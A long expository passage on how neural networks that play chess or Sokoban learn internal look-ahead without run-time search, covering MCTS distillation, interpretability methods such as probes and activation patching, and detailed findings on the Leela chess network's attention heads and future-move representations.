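# Learned look-ahead in game-playing, puzzle-solving and language networks that run without search

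## Search, networks trained to copy it, and how to test for look-ahead

Learned look-ahead means that a neural network has learned in training to compute its present choice from internal representations of later moves, or of what those moves lead to. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Researchers have reported look-ahead in a network that plays chess, in networks that solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and in language models, which can end a line of verse on a rhyme even though they write one word or piece of a word at a time.

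Computers have looked ahead in board games for decades, but always by running a search that a programmer wrote. Nobody wrote a search into these networks, so if they look ahead, they learned to do so because it lowered their error or raised their reward during training. The chess network was trained to copy the results of a search, which could produce either a network that searches or one that reaches the same answers in another way. The Sokoban networks offer a comparison because they learned from reward alone, with no search to copy.

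### Search at run time

A run-time search is a program outside the network that tries out sequences of moves before playing one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) contains a puzzle that is a useful small example. White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black must take the knight with a pawn, and a white rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. The tree below adds an invented alternative, a quiet move to which Black has two replies.

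```
White to move
├── knight to g6
│     └── pawn takes knight
│           └── rook to h4, checkmate    +1
└── quiet move
      ├── Black defends                   0
      └── Black overlooks the threat     +1
```

The numbers are outcomes for White, +1 for a win and 0 for a draw. A search carries them back from the ends of the branches. After the quiet move, Black will pick the reply worth 0, so the quiet move is worth 0. After the knight move, Black has no choice, so the knight move is worth +1 and the search selects it. This rule, in which each side picks what is best for itself, is called minimax. A program that stopped after Black's reply and counted the pieces would reject the knight move, because White has lost the knight by then and the checkmate is still one move away.

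A "move" means one player's turn (chess players call it a ply), so the checkmate is the third move and White's second turn. The principal variation is the best line of play for both sides. A move's target square is the square where the piece lands, which here is g6 for the first move and h4 for the third.

Search trees grow quickly with depth. With thirty legal moves at every turn, there are 27,000 lines of three moves and more than 24 million lines of five. Stockfish, a classical chess engine, examined 70 million positions a second and dropped a branch once another was provably better. DeepMind's program AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and did not lose any of its 100 games against Stockfish. It could examine so few because a neural network directed its search.

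*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's network as one function with two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible move, and the value estimates the outcome of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses both outputs in a short cycle, which it repeats 800 times per search in AlphaZero's training. Each cycle follows moves down the tree from the current position until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once. The policy supplies starting probabilities, or priors, for the moves available there, and the value supplies a score. The search then carries the score back up the path, adding one visit to each move and including the score in that move's average. The score's sign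 is reversed at each turn because a good position for White is a bad one for Black. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a later paper on AlphaZero's chess, writes the average as Q = W/N, where W is the total of the scores and N is the number of visits.

What remains is the rule for choosing a path. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an engine that follows AlphaZero's design, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out its version. At every position the search follows the move a with the largest

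Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

where P(a) is the prior, N(a) the visits to that move so far, ΣN the visits to all moves from the position, and c a number that grows slowly as the search goes on. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy likes and the search has hardly tried.

Suppose that the moves at the root of the tree have received 100 visits in total and c is 2. A quiet move has a prior of 0.6, 70 visits and an average value of 0.10. The knight sacrifice has a prior of 0.05, but the search has begun to find the checkmate in its 4 visits, and its average value is 0.50. The quiet move scores 0.10 + 2 × 0.6 × 10/71, or about 0.27. The sacrifice scores 0.50 + 2 × 0.05 × 10/5, or 0.70, so the search visits it next. When the budget runs out, the engine plays the most visited move, which can differ from the move the policy rated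 highest.

MCTS averages the scores below a move, while minimax takes the highest or lowest. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas minimax passes the biggest error up to the root.

### Copying the result of a search

The visit counts also serve as training data. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that the search concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest values, so its move preferences improve on those of the policy it started from. Training the policy network to reproduce these preferences is called distillation of search. It gives the next search a better prior, and the cycle repeats.

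The target for each move is its share of the visits:

π(a) = N(a) / ΣN

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives a more general form that first raises every count to the power 1/τ, where τ is a "temperature". At a temperature of 1 the simple fraction comes back. If p(a) is the probability that the network gives to move a, the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy

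L = −Σ π(a) ln p(a)

AlphaZero's full loss has two more terms, one for the error of the value estimate and one that keeps the weights small.

If a search of 800 visits splits them 600, 150 and 50 over three moves, the targets are 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. A network that outputs probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 has a loss of 1.42. The lowest possible loss is 0.70, which the network reaches when its probabilities equal the targets. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the raw score behind each probability in proportion to the target minus the network's probability, π(a) − p(a), which is +0.55 for the first move, −0.51 for the second and −0.04 for the third.

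The search went down 800 paths, but the network receives only three numbers from it. It gets no record of which replies the search considered, how deep it went or why the second move fell behind. The loss depends only on the network's output, so two networks with the same output have the same loss, even if one recognised a pattern and the other worked out a checkmate.

A network trained to copy a search's results cannot literally copy its method. A search of 800 simulations calls its network hundreds of times, while a policy network of the same size has to answer in a single call. Any look-ahead in that call must be a compressed procedure learned in training. This applies to the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues examined, which learned from searches by an earlier model.

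### Heuristics, look-ahead, plans and search

A policy network that gives the knight sacrifice a high probability might be applying heuristics, rules that respond only to the present position. Jenner and colleagues mention the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network could favour just from where the pieces stand. Similarly, a network could have learned that giving up a knight next to a hemmed-in king often wins, without representing the rook's later move to h4.

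If the network looks ahead, some of its internal activity represents the later move rook to h4, and the probability of knight to g6 depends on that activity. Look-ahead in this sense requires only one line of play. A plan is a longer represented sequence of future actions. The idea of a plan is especially useful in Sokoban, where a solution takes many steps and pushes in a workable order, and a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

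Internal search goes beyond look-ahead because the network would also have to generate several candidate plans, evaluate them and select one. In the puzzle, it would represent both the sacrifice and the quiet move with Black's defence, and choose its output by comparing them. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead, but not that it searches, because they did not test whether it compares lines. They also do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. A network can use heuristics for most positions and still look ahead in the hard ones.

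Researchers disagree about how much of this should be called "planning". Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, judge by behaviour. They trained the DRC, a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step), by model-free reinforcement learning, that is, from reward alone, with no model of the environment supplied. They then looked for three marks of a planner. It should cope with new situations drawn from a vast space of possible layouts, learn from relatively little data, and do better when given more time to compute. To justify ignoring the mechanism, they ask whether a deep network that learned through distillation to emulate a planning process almost perfectly should be denied the name "planner" because of how it works inside.

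The three marks are reasonable to expect of a planner, but they are indirect evidence. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that another mechanism might produce the same behaviour in the environments researchers test. They set three conditions on the inside of the network: it must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions. Reinforcement learning researchers usually also require an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and accept any means of predicting consequences. They argue that their definition stays close to older ones, such as symbolic AI's, in which planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

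Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish having a plan from searching for one. In their definition, a network causally represents a plan if a simple model can extract the future actions from the network's current internal state with sufficient accuracy, and if changing that state changes the actions to match. They define search as a process that generates multiple complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value.

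Whether a network counts as searching depends on the definition. A network that holds one plan, finds a fault in it and repairs it would meet the conditions of Bush and colleagues, but it would not be searching under the 2024 definition because it never compares alternative plans. Both groups studied the internals of DRC networks that play Sokoban. Bush and colleagues thought the process strongly resembled a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the goals. The 2024 paper reported that the network represents a plan that causally affects its moves, but concluded, with low confidence, that it does no explicit search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced part of the process in the weights and described a form of backtracking from blocked routes, which brings the two interpretations closer.

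Under the behavioural definition, a distilled network is a planner if it copies a search well enough. Researchers can't use this definition to distinguish a network that learned to search from one that learned only the answers. To do that, they have to examine the network's internal computations.

### Reading and altering a network's activations

The chess network and the language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each position in its input. The positions are the 64 squares of the board in Leela and the words or pieces of words in a language model. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input.

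The network updates the lists in a series of layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every pair of positions that sets how much information moves from one to the other, so on a chessboard each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. The layer's feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to each position's running list, called the residual stream, so later layers can use them. After the last layer, an output stage turns the lists into a score for each move and the scores into probabilities. The DRC has a different design that applies the same few layers repeatedly, but it also keeps a list of numbers for each square of the board.

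A **probe** is a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from a network's activations. To build one for the target square of the third move, a researcher runs the network on thousands of puzzles, records the activations, labels them with the correct squares and fits the classifier to those labels. The simplest probes are linear. A linear probe has one vector w for each possible answer and scores that answer by the dot product w · g, where g is the vector of activations.

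A probe needs a control, because it may predict well by computing the answer itself rather than reading it from the network. Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, and Bush and colleagues trained their control on the raw board. If the real probe does much better than the control, the network has computed something that makes the fact easy to read. A poor result is harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss a fact that the network stores in a non-linear form.

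Even an accurate probe may detect information that the network never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a language model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, yet the task requires no planning. In a Sokoban-playing network, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to predict the direction in which the agent would leave each square and another to do the same for the boxes. The agent probe had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms, of 72.3 out of 100. When they altered the activations so that its prediction changed, the agent's behaviour changed to match in only 7.1% of cases. The box probe scored 86.4, and behaviour followed its altered predictions in 49.3% of cases, about seven times as often.

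Researchers who study language models define their terms with this caution in mind. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes "planning-compatible" representations, which a probe can detect, from causally active planning sites, which only an intervention can confirm. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise counts a model as planning for a later word only if an internal feature both encodes that word and influences its production.

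In **activation patching**, one such intervention, the researcher runs the network on a position and on a slightly altered version of it, then reruns the original with one activation replaced by its value from the altered run. If the output changes, that activation carried information that differed between the two positions and that the output depends on. In the knight puzzle, Jenner and colleagues altered the square h6, then patched one square at a time, layer by layer.

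What patching can reveal depends on how the position is altered. Patching cannot detect information that is the same in both positions, and a drastic alteration changes nearly everything. Jenner and colleagues generated many small alterations and kept those that changed Leela's preferred move a lot but hardly affected a smaller, weaker network. Such changes should mostly leave intact the shallow patterns that both networks recognise. Patching can locate information but cannot identify it. A large effect on h4 shows that something about h4 matters, but a probe is needed to establish that it is the third move.

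**Ablation** sets a component or connection to zero to measure what it contributes. A researcher can cut only the attention weight that carries information from h4 to g6 and leave the other 4,095 in that head unchanged. But the network may never produce a zero there in normal use, so the output may get worse simply because the activations are abnormal. Comparing the result with the same cut on a random square helps here too. A weak effect does not prove that the component is unused, since another one may supply the same information.

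**Steering** adds a chosen direction to the activations to change what the network does. Bush and colleagues added a vector that a probe had learned, such as the one for "a box will leave this square to the right", to the activations at that square and watched where the box went. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar length. Taufeeque and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, added only as much of the vector as the probe's score needed to reach a set level. The agent could act at random if the level was too high and might not respond if it was too low. Steering shows that a direction can control behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the network relies on that direction in ordinary play, because the addition may create a state that would never arise otherwise.

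In chess experiments, researchers measure an intervention's effect as a log-odds reduction, which is how far the log-odds of a move fall. A move with probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1−p)), so a move with a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. Jenner and colleagues measured an average reduction of 1.88 for one of their patches. A reduction of that size would lower the move's log-odds from 0 to −1.88 and its probability from 50% to 1/(1 + e^1.88), or about 13%.

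The log-odds scale makes effects comparable when the starting probabilities differ. In one puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues cut a single attention weight, and the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. That drop is less than five percentage points, but it is a log-odds reduction of 1.79, nearly the same as a fall from 50% to 13%.

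## How a chess network stores a future move and uses it now

On 2 June 2024, Jenner and colleagues posted the first evidence of learned look-ahead in a network built to play well rather than to be studied, the chess network Leela. Brinkmann and colleagues had already found a reasoning algorithm in a small transformer they had trained to find paths through trees. Leela is much larger, and no comparably simple method solves chess.

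The researchers' running example was a puzzle in which White sacrifices a knight on g6 so that a rook can move from d4 to h4 with checkmate.

### The network

The network is Leela's T82, the strongest version the project officially supported when the study began. It has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and 109 million weights, about as many as the smallest GPT-2 language model. Leela's developers trained it by supervised learning on games that an earlier Leela network had played with MCTS. The training targets did not include later moves, so any representation of the rook on h4 would be something the network learned as a way to predict the visit shares.

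A slightly smaller Leela network, playing from its policy alone, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. That is clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs.

The network represents each of the 64 squares with a list of 768 numbers. At the input, the list records which piece stands on the square, whether it belongs to the side to move, and which other squares some kind of piece could reach from there in one move. Each layer has 24 attention heads, for a total of 360. The feed-forward parts are unusually small for a transformer, so much of the network's capacity goes into moving information between squares.

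After the last layer, the output stage for moves computes two vectors for every square. One, a(s), describes the square s as the start of a move, and the other, b(t), describes the square t as a destination. The score of a move is their dot product:

score(s → t) = a(s) · b(t)

The score for knight to g6 therefore depends only on the final activations at the knight's current square and at g6. Information the network computes about h4 can raise that score only by reaching one of those two squares. This design led Jenner and colleagues to their working hypothesis that Leela also stores later moves on the squares where pieces start or land.

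In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in BT4, a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into many small features, most of them active on only a few squares, and measured how much each feature affected the chosen move. In deeper layers, a larger share of the effect came from features on the move's start and target squares. This result concerns the move about to be played, so the claim about later moves needs separate evidence.

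Leela normally receives the last eight positions of a game, but Jenner and colleagues trained it a little further so that it could work without the earlier ones. They wanted to alter positions automatically, and having to invent a plausible history for each altered board would have made that much harder. The adjusted network was as strong as the original, and the heads they had already interpreted seemed to work as before.

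### Choosing the puzzles and the altered boards

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves. The first experiments on such puzzles gave promising but noisy results, often with small effects. In the post announcing the study, Jenner suspected that simple pattern matching was enough to solve many of the puzzles.

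The remedy was a second, much weaker network called Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 weights. Jenner and colleagues kept a puzzle if it met these conditions:

- Little Demon 2 gave no more than 10% to any of the moves that the solver has to find.
- T82 gave at least 50% to every one of those moves.
- Little Demon 2 gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

In the knight puzzle, the weak network should miss both the sacrifice and the checkmate but predict that the pawn will take the knight. The reply must be obvious so that the researchers know which third move to look for. If Black had two good answers, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose. They also required T82 to solve the puzzle, because a network that fails might be representing any of many wrong lines.

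About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Sandmann and colleagues later got 23,601 using the same criteria. Results on these puzzles show what T82 can do that a weak network cannot, but they are a poor guide to how often T82 looks ahead in an ordinary game. In a comment under his team's post, Jenner said his anecdotal impression was that the mechanisms were much less common in random positions. He added that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game.

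The filter also increased the share of sacrifices. The first and second moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. This happens when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved there. The knight puzzle is typical, with both moves landing on g6.

Little Demon 2 was also used to choose the altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square, which typically gave a few hundred legal boards. The program kept a board only if T82's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while Little Demon 2's log-odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. It dropped boards that gave the player a much better position, for example by putting the enemy queen where a piece could take it. From the rest, it picked the board on which Little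 Demon 2's move probabilities changed least.

In the knight puzzle, the chosen alteration was on h6. That square lies between h4 and the black king on h8, so a piece there would block the rook's check, and the sacrifice would just lose a knight. A player who never considered the rook's move could easily miss the difference.

### The square where the rook will land

When Jenner and colleagues patched one square and one layer at a time, the square with the largest effect changed as they went deeper into the network:

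| Layers | Square that matters most | Its role in the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Early | h6 | The two boards differ here |
| Middle | h4 | The rook will land here on the third move |
| Late | g6 | The knight lands here on the first move |

The first and last rows are predictable from the architecture, but the role of h4 is not. The input differs only on h6, so there is nothing else to patch in early layers, and the output stage computes the knight move's score partly from g6.

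The averages over all the puzzles showed the same order. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, excluding the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged 0.55, equivalent to the correct move's probability falling from 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because the researchers picked the most damaging square separately for each puzzle, while the hypothesis was tested on a square specified in advance.

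By the middle layers, the activations at h4 differ according to what is on h6, and Leela's preference for the knight move depends on that difference. One would expect this if the network had computed whether a rook on h4 gives checkmate.

When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, that square does not stand out in the same way. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that disturbing the network's information about it may not make the first move look any worse. The second explanation makes sense in chess terms, since a sacrifice looks at least as good when the opponent's best reply is ignored. They also do not know why Leela seems to store so much more on the squares pieces move to than on the squares they leave.

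### Carrying the information back to the first move

Information stored at h4 has to reach g6 before it can help the network choose the knight move. To find out how it gets there, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other head.

In an attention head, every square produces a query vector and a key vector. The larger the dot product of one square's query with another square's key, the more information the first square receives from the second. Leela adds another term to this product, computed from the whole board. In L12H12, the attention weight with the first move's target as the query and the third move's target as the key is often large, and in 29.8% of the puzzles it is the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. In the knight puzzle, this link runs from h4 to g6. The researchers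 describe it as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

Leela computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, yet in over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one to zero cost the correct move more than 1.5 in log-odds. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The head's layer also fits the patching results, in which the third move's target is important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target matters most after layer 12.

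L12H12 is probably not the only route. Patching the third move's target caused an average drop of 1.88, whereas cutting this link caused a drop of 1.5 or more in only a minority of puzzles. The interventions differ, because patching puts in false information while cutting only removes information. Still, the gap suggests that other heads carry part of the information, and Jenner and colleagues think such heads may well exist.

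The result also depends heavily on sacrifices. In the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, cutting the single link has less effect than cutting the other 4,095 weights. L12H12 matters less overall in these puzzles and may be doing something different. The other experiments showed the same pattern in both groups of puzzles, though the effects were generally much weaker in the different-square group.

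This could mean that the link leads to the second move's target, which in most puzzles is the same square as the first move's target. The researchers tested this on puzzles where the two squares differ. Cutting the link to the second move's target had an even smaller effect than cutting the link to the first move's target, so the important link seems to be the one to the first move's target.

### Working out what the rook would do

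The square h4 is useful to White only because of what a rook can do from there. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads that could supply this information, which they call piece movement heads because their attention follows the way a particular piece moves. A knight head, for example, connects squares that are a knight's move apart. The researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting attention patterns in random positions. These heads are spread fairly evenly through the layers and make up more than a fifth of all the heads in the network. The team suspects that Leela handles queens mostly by combining rook and bishop heads.

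Such heads are useful for tracking pieces on their current squares. The hypothesis was that Leela also uses them for a piece on a square it has not yet reached. For example, a rook head could carry information from h4 along the h-file to the black king while the rook is still on d4.

To test this, the researchers took the type of piece that makes the third move and cut the flow of information out of its target square in all the heads for that type. In the knight puzzle, that would mean cutting every rook head's weights out of h4 except the one from h4 to d4. Keeping that weight would let the network still represent the rook's move and lose only its consequences. They used only puzzles whose principal variation is longer than three moves, so that there was something left to work out after the third. This excludes the knight puzzle, which ends too early.

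In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5. This intervention removes up to 63 weights in each head, far more than the single link removed in L12H12, so a larger effect is expected. In the more informative controls, cutting the heads for other kinds of piece or cutting at a random square had little effect. If Leela only treated the target square as generally important, it should matter much less whether the cut was in the rook heads or the knight heads.

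Interfering with look-ahead also changes how Leela judges the position. The value estimate comes from the same 15 layers as the policy, and the researchers saw similar patterns when they repeated the experiments with the log-odds of winning as their measure. Intervening on L12H12 lowered those log-odds by 0.49. The only new finding was that another head, L14H3, seemed very important for the value estimate.

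Lin and colleagues found features in BT4 that function similarly to the piece movement heads. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing on h7 because a bishop on d3 protects that square. Three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Cutting the flow from d3 in all three lowered the probability of the checkmate only from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%. Lin and colleagues conclude that features with similar functions are spread over several layers, so losing one has little effect. If T82 is built in the same way, this could help explain why a single link in L12H12 is decisive in only some puzzles.

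This checkmate takes only one move, so the example shows how Leela relates pieces to squares rather than how it looks ahead. Lin and colleagues report that, in another position, their method recovered the look-ahead found in T82, with a more complete chain of computation.

### Reading the third move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to test whether Leela's activations identify which square is the third move's target. They modelled it on the attention head L12H12, where the query from the first move's target square often matches the key of the third move's target square. The probe is bilinear, meaning it combines the activations of two squares and is linear in each.

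Let t₁ be the first move's target square, which anyone can read off Leela's output, and let h(y) be the activations at a square y. The probe gives each of the 64 squares a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

s(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)) + c

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = e^s(y) / Σ e^s(z)

The sum runs over all squares z. The matrices U and V, which the probe learns, each compress 768 numbers to 32. The constant c is the same for every square, so it cancels out of the probabilities.

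As a small example of the formula, suppose there are only three candidate squares and two numbers per square. V turns the activations at g6 into (1, 2), and U turns those at h4, a1 and e1 into (2, 1.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Leaving out c, the scores are 5 for h4, 2 for a1 and 1 for e1, which gives h4 a probability of about 94%. The probe succeeds if the same U and V pick out the right square across many puzzles, wherever the pieces are.

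The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The control probe, on the copy of Leela with random weights, reached only 15%. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the analysis on puzzles that Leela fails to solve. They also ran it on their own set of solved puzzles, where accuracy was 90%.

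The 92% is the accuracy for the third move's target square. The paper's abstract presents it as accuracy for the move itself, but a move also has a starting square, and more than one piece may be able to reach the same target. Jenner and colleagues predict the starting square with a second bilinear probe, which has its own matrices. They train this probe with the correct target squares and test it with the targets that the first probe predicts. They don't report a separate score for getting both squares right. Accuracy for the whole move can't be higher than 92% and may be lower.

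In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a December 2024 podcast interview, Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would have been suggestive but hard to interpret. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made Leela play worse, but so did similar random changes. The team also had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a different move. The probe and the interventions support each other less directly. The probe is plainly about the third move but shows only a correlation, while the interventions show an effect on the output but need some interpretation before they count as evidence of look-ahead.

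### Uneven effects and the pattern-recognition objection

The effects vary a lot between puzzles, which the averages don't show. Jenner told Filan that the effects are inconsistent but tend to be large where they occur. A small intervention often lowers the top move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, yet some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. The team looked at some of these by hand and could usually find a reason for the missing effect. Jenner conceded that this perhaps should not convince readers, and explanations found case by case after the fact are weak evidence.

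A reader of the post by Jenner and colleagues used the same knight puzzle to make the more basic objection that Leela might have learned a pattern that spans several moves. In this pattern, knight to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop controls g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, the network would learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can retreat to h6, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Patching h4 would also damage this kind of network's play, because it too would need information about that square.

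The two kinds of network would differ in how well they handle new positions. A network that looks ahead could follow the moves to the rook's check and notice that the bishop can block it, even if no training game contained such a block, whereas a network that relied on the pattern would need to have seen such an exception in training.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between the two. A network could learn the trick only for these exact squares, for the mirror image as well, or, more generally still, for any pawn that cannot safely capture because it shields its king. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle. His main evidence was that the same attention heads seem to process future moves across a broad range of positions.

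This is good evidence against the idea that Leela has stored thousands of unrelated tricks, because unrelated tricks would not need a common link from the third move's target to the first's. It does not settle how Leela would handle a tactic missing from its training. To try to settle this, the reader suggested training a network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced checkmate, with one tactical motif removed from the checkmate examples only. A network that follows its own predicted moves to the end should still recognise checkmates that use the motif, while one that relies on patterns should not. Jenner expected a network to pass this test if the motif was narrow, but was much less sure it would pass if the motif was broad.

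The experiments also don't show which algorithm Leela uses. As Jenner explained to Filan, Leela might start from a promising checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might take each possible first move and work out a good follow-up. Either method would make the third move's target square important. The study follows only the best line, up to the third move and its consequences. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) later extended the work to moves further ahead and to alternative lines.

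Leela may still be looking ahead in positions where the experiments find no effect. Jenner told Filan he guesses that some look-ahead happens in every position, because a neural network probably has difficulty switching a circuit off completely. In many positions, heuristics would be enough to find the move, so removing the look-ahead would not change the answer.

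## How many moves and how many lines the chess network considers

In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Cruz extended the experiments on Leela from the third move to the fifth and seventh. Cruz also tested positions where Leela rates two first moves about equally. These positions matter most for the question of internal search, because a network could follow one line very deeply without comparing it with another.

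### Labelling puzzles by where the moves land

The attention head L12H12 behaves differently when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and longer lines can combine such captures in many more ways. Cruz therefore labels each puzzle with a row of digits, one per move. Moves that land on the same square get the same digit, and each new square gets the next unused digit. The knight puzzle is a 112, because its first two moves land on g6 and its third on h4. If all three moves land on different squares, the puzzle is a 123. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent captures the player's piece on one square, then captures another on a second square, and the player's last move lands on a third.

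The labels leave out the squares that pieces start from, because patching those had almost no effect. Letters describe a pattern that can begin at any of the player's turns:

| Pattern | What happens | Moves 1–3 | Moves 3–5 | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player lands elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
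| ACC | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The last column applies to both the third move and the fifth, which is Cruz's main reason for thinking that Leela handles them similarly.

### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz reused the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues to study the fifth move. Seven-move puzzles are rarer, so Cruz collected a new set of about 2,200 and relaxed the filter. The new filter allowed puzzles where the weak comparison network gave the first move a probability of up to 20%, and it ignored that network's prediction of the opponent's reply. Cruz reported results only for groups with at least 50 puzzles.

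Patching the fifth move's target square changed the log-odds of the correct first move in most groups, although the effect was barely visible in 11233 puzzles. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most groups. That effect was still weakest for the ACC pattern, but about equal for AAC and ABC. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

Probe accuracy also falls with each later move in 1123456 puzzles, where the player's four moves land on four different squares. For the seventh move, accuracy is low and only slightly better than that of the control probe on a network with random weights. Accuracy rises through the layers and then drops sharply at the last one, probably because the output stage mainly needs the next move.

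The weak seventh-move result may understate what Leela can do. The filter required Leela to give at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves of the solution, but set no condition on the last four. In some puzzles Leela may have been representing a different continuation, which would be scored as an error because the probe was trained on the official solution.

The opponent's moves are harder to interpret. Patching the target square of the second or fourth move has no clear effect of its own, yet probes can find both squares. In 12345 puzzles, the fourth move is harder to read from the activations than the fifth. This suggests that Leela can represent where its own piece will go without settling how the opponent will reply, since an error at the fourth move should usually carry over to the fifth if Leela built the line one move at a time. Another possible explanation is that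 the opponent has several equally poor fourth moves, since the filter made only the first reply predictable.

### Attention heads that follow a pattern

L12H12 carries information from the third move's target square to the first's in 112 puzzles, but it does not seem to be specialised for the third move. Cruz found that the head carries nothing from the third move's square in 122 puzzles, and that in 11223 puzzles it carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first's, and also to the third's.

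The head seems to respond to the relation between the squares. It links C back to A, or to the first move's square, when the moves follow the pattern AAC, less strongly when they follow ABC, and not at all when they follow ACC. An 11223 puzzle contains AAC twice, at moves 1–3 and 3–5, and the later occurrence often takes precedence. A few seven-move groups also show a small flow from the seventh move's square to the first's.

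An attention head computes the link between two squares from their activations, and Leela's input does not number future moves. A link learned for "after the capture here, a piece lands there" could therefore work any number of moves ahead, provided earlier layers have produced the right activations.

Cruz reports exceptions to the rule. In 12334 puzzles, moves 3–5 follow AAC, so the main flow should start at the fifth move's square, but it starts at the third move's square. In 12344 puzzles, the head seems to be doing something else entirely. Cruz derived the rule from these same results, so it still needs to be tested on new puzzles.

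Other heads do some of the same work as L12H12, as the gap between the patching and ablation results in the 2024 study had suggested. L12H17 also carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square, but it matters mainly in longer puzzles. It is most active when the line opens with a capture on the first square and the fourth and fifth moves land on different squares. If the fifth move returns to the first square, Leela relies on L12H17 more than on L12H12. A third head, L13H3, has a similar but smaller role.

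Of the two main heads, L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 matters more when it does not. The knight puzzle is a 112 puzzle that ends in checkmate, so it is close to the ideal case for L12H12. In three-move 122 and 123 puzzles, patching any single head has little effect. Leela may still look ahead in those puzzles by distributing the computation across many heads, but researchers have not traced how.

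### Two good first moves

A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues suggested that a network able to follow one line should be able to follow several in parallel, since networks usually have spare computing power. Jenner strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines, but said it might instead examine one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a move that looks safe.

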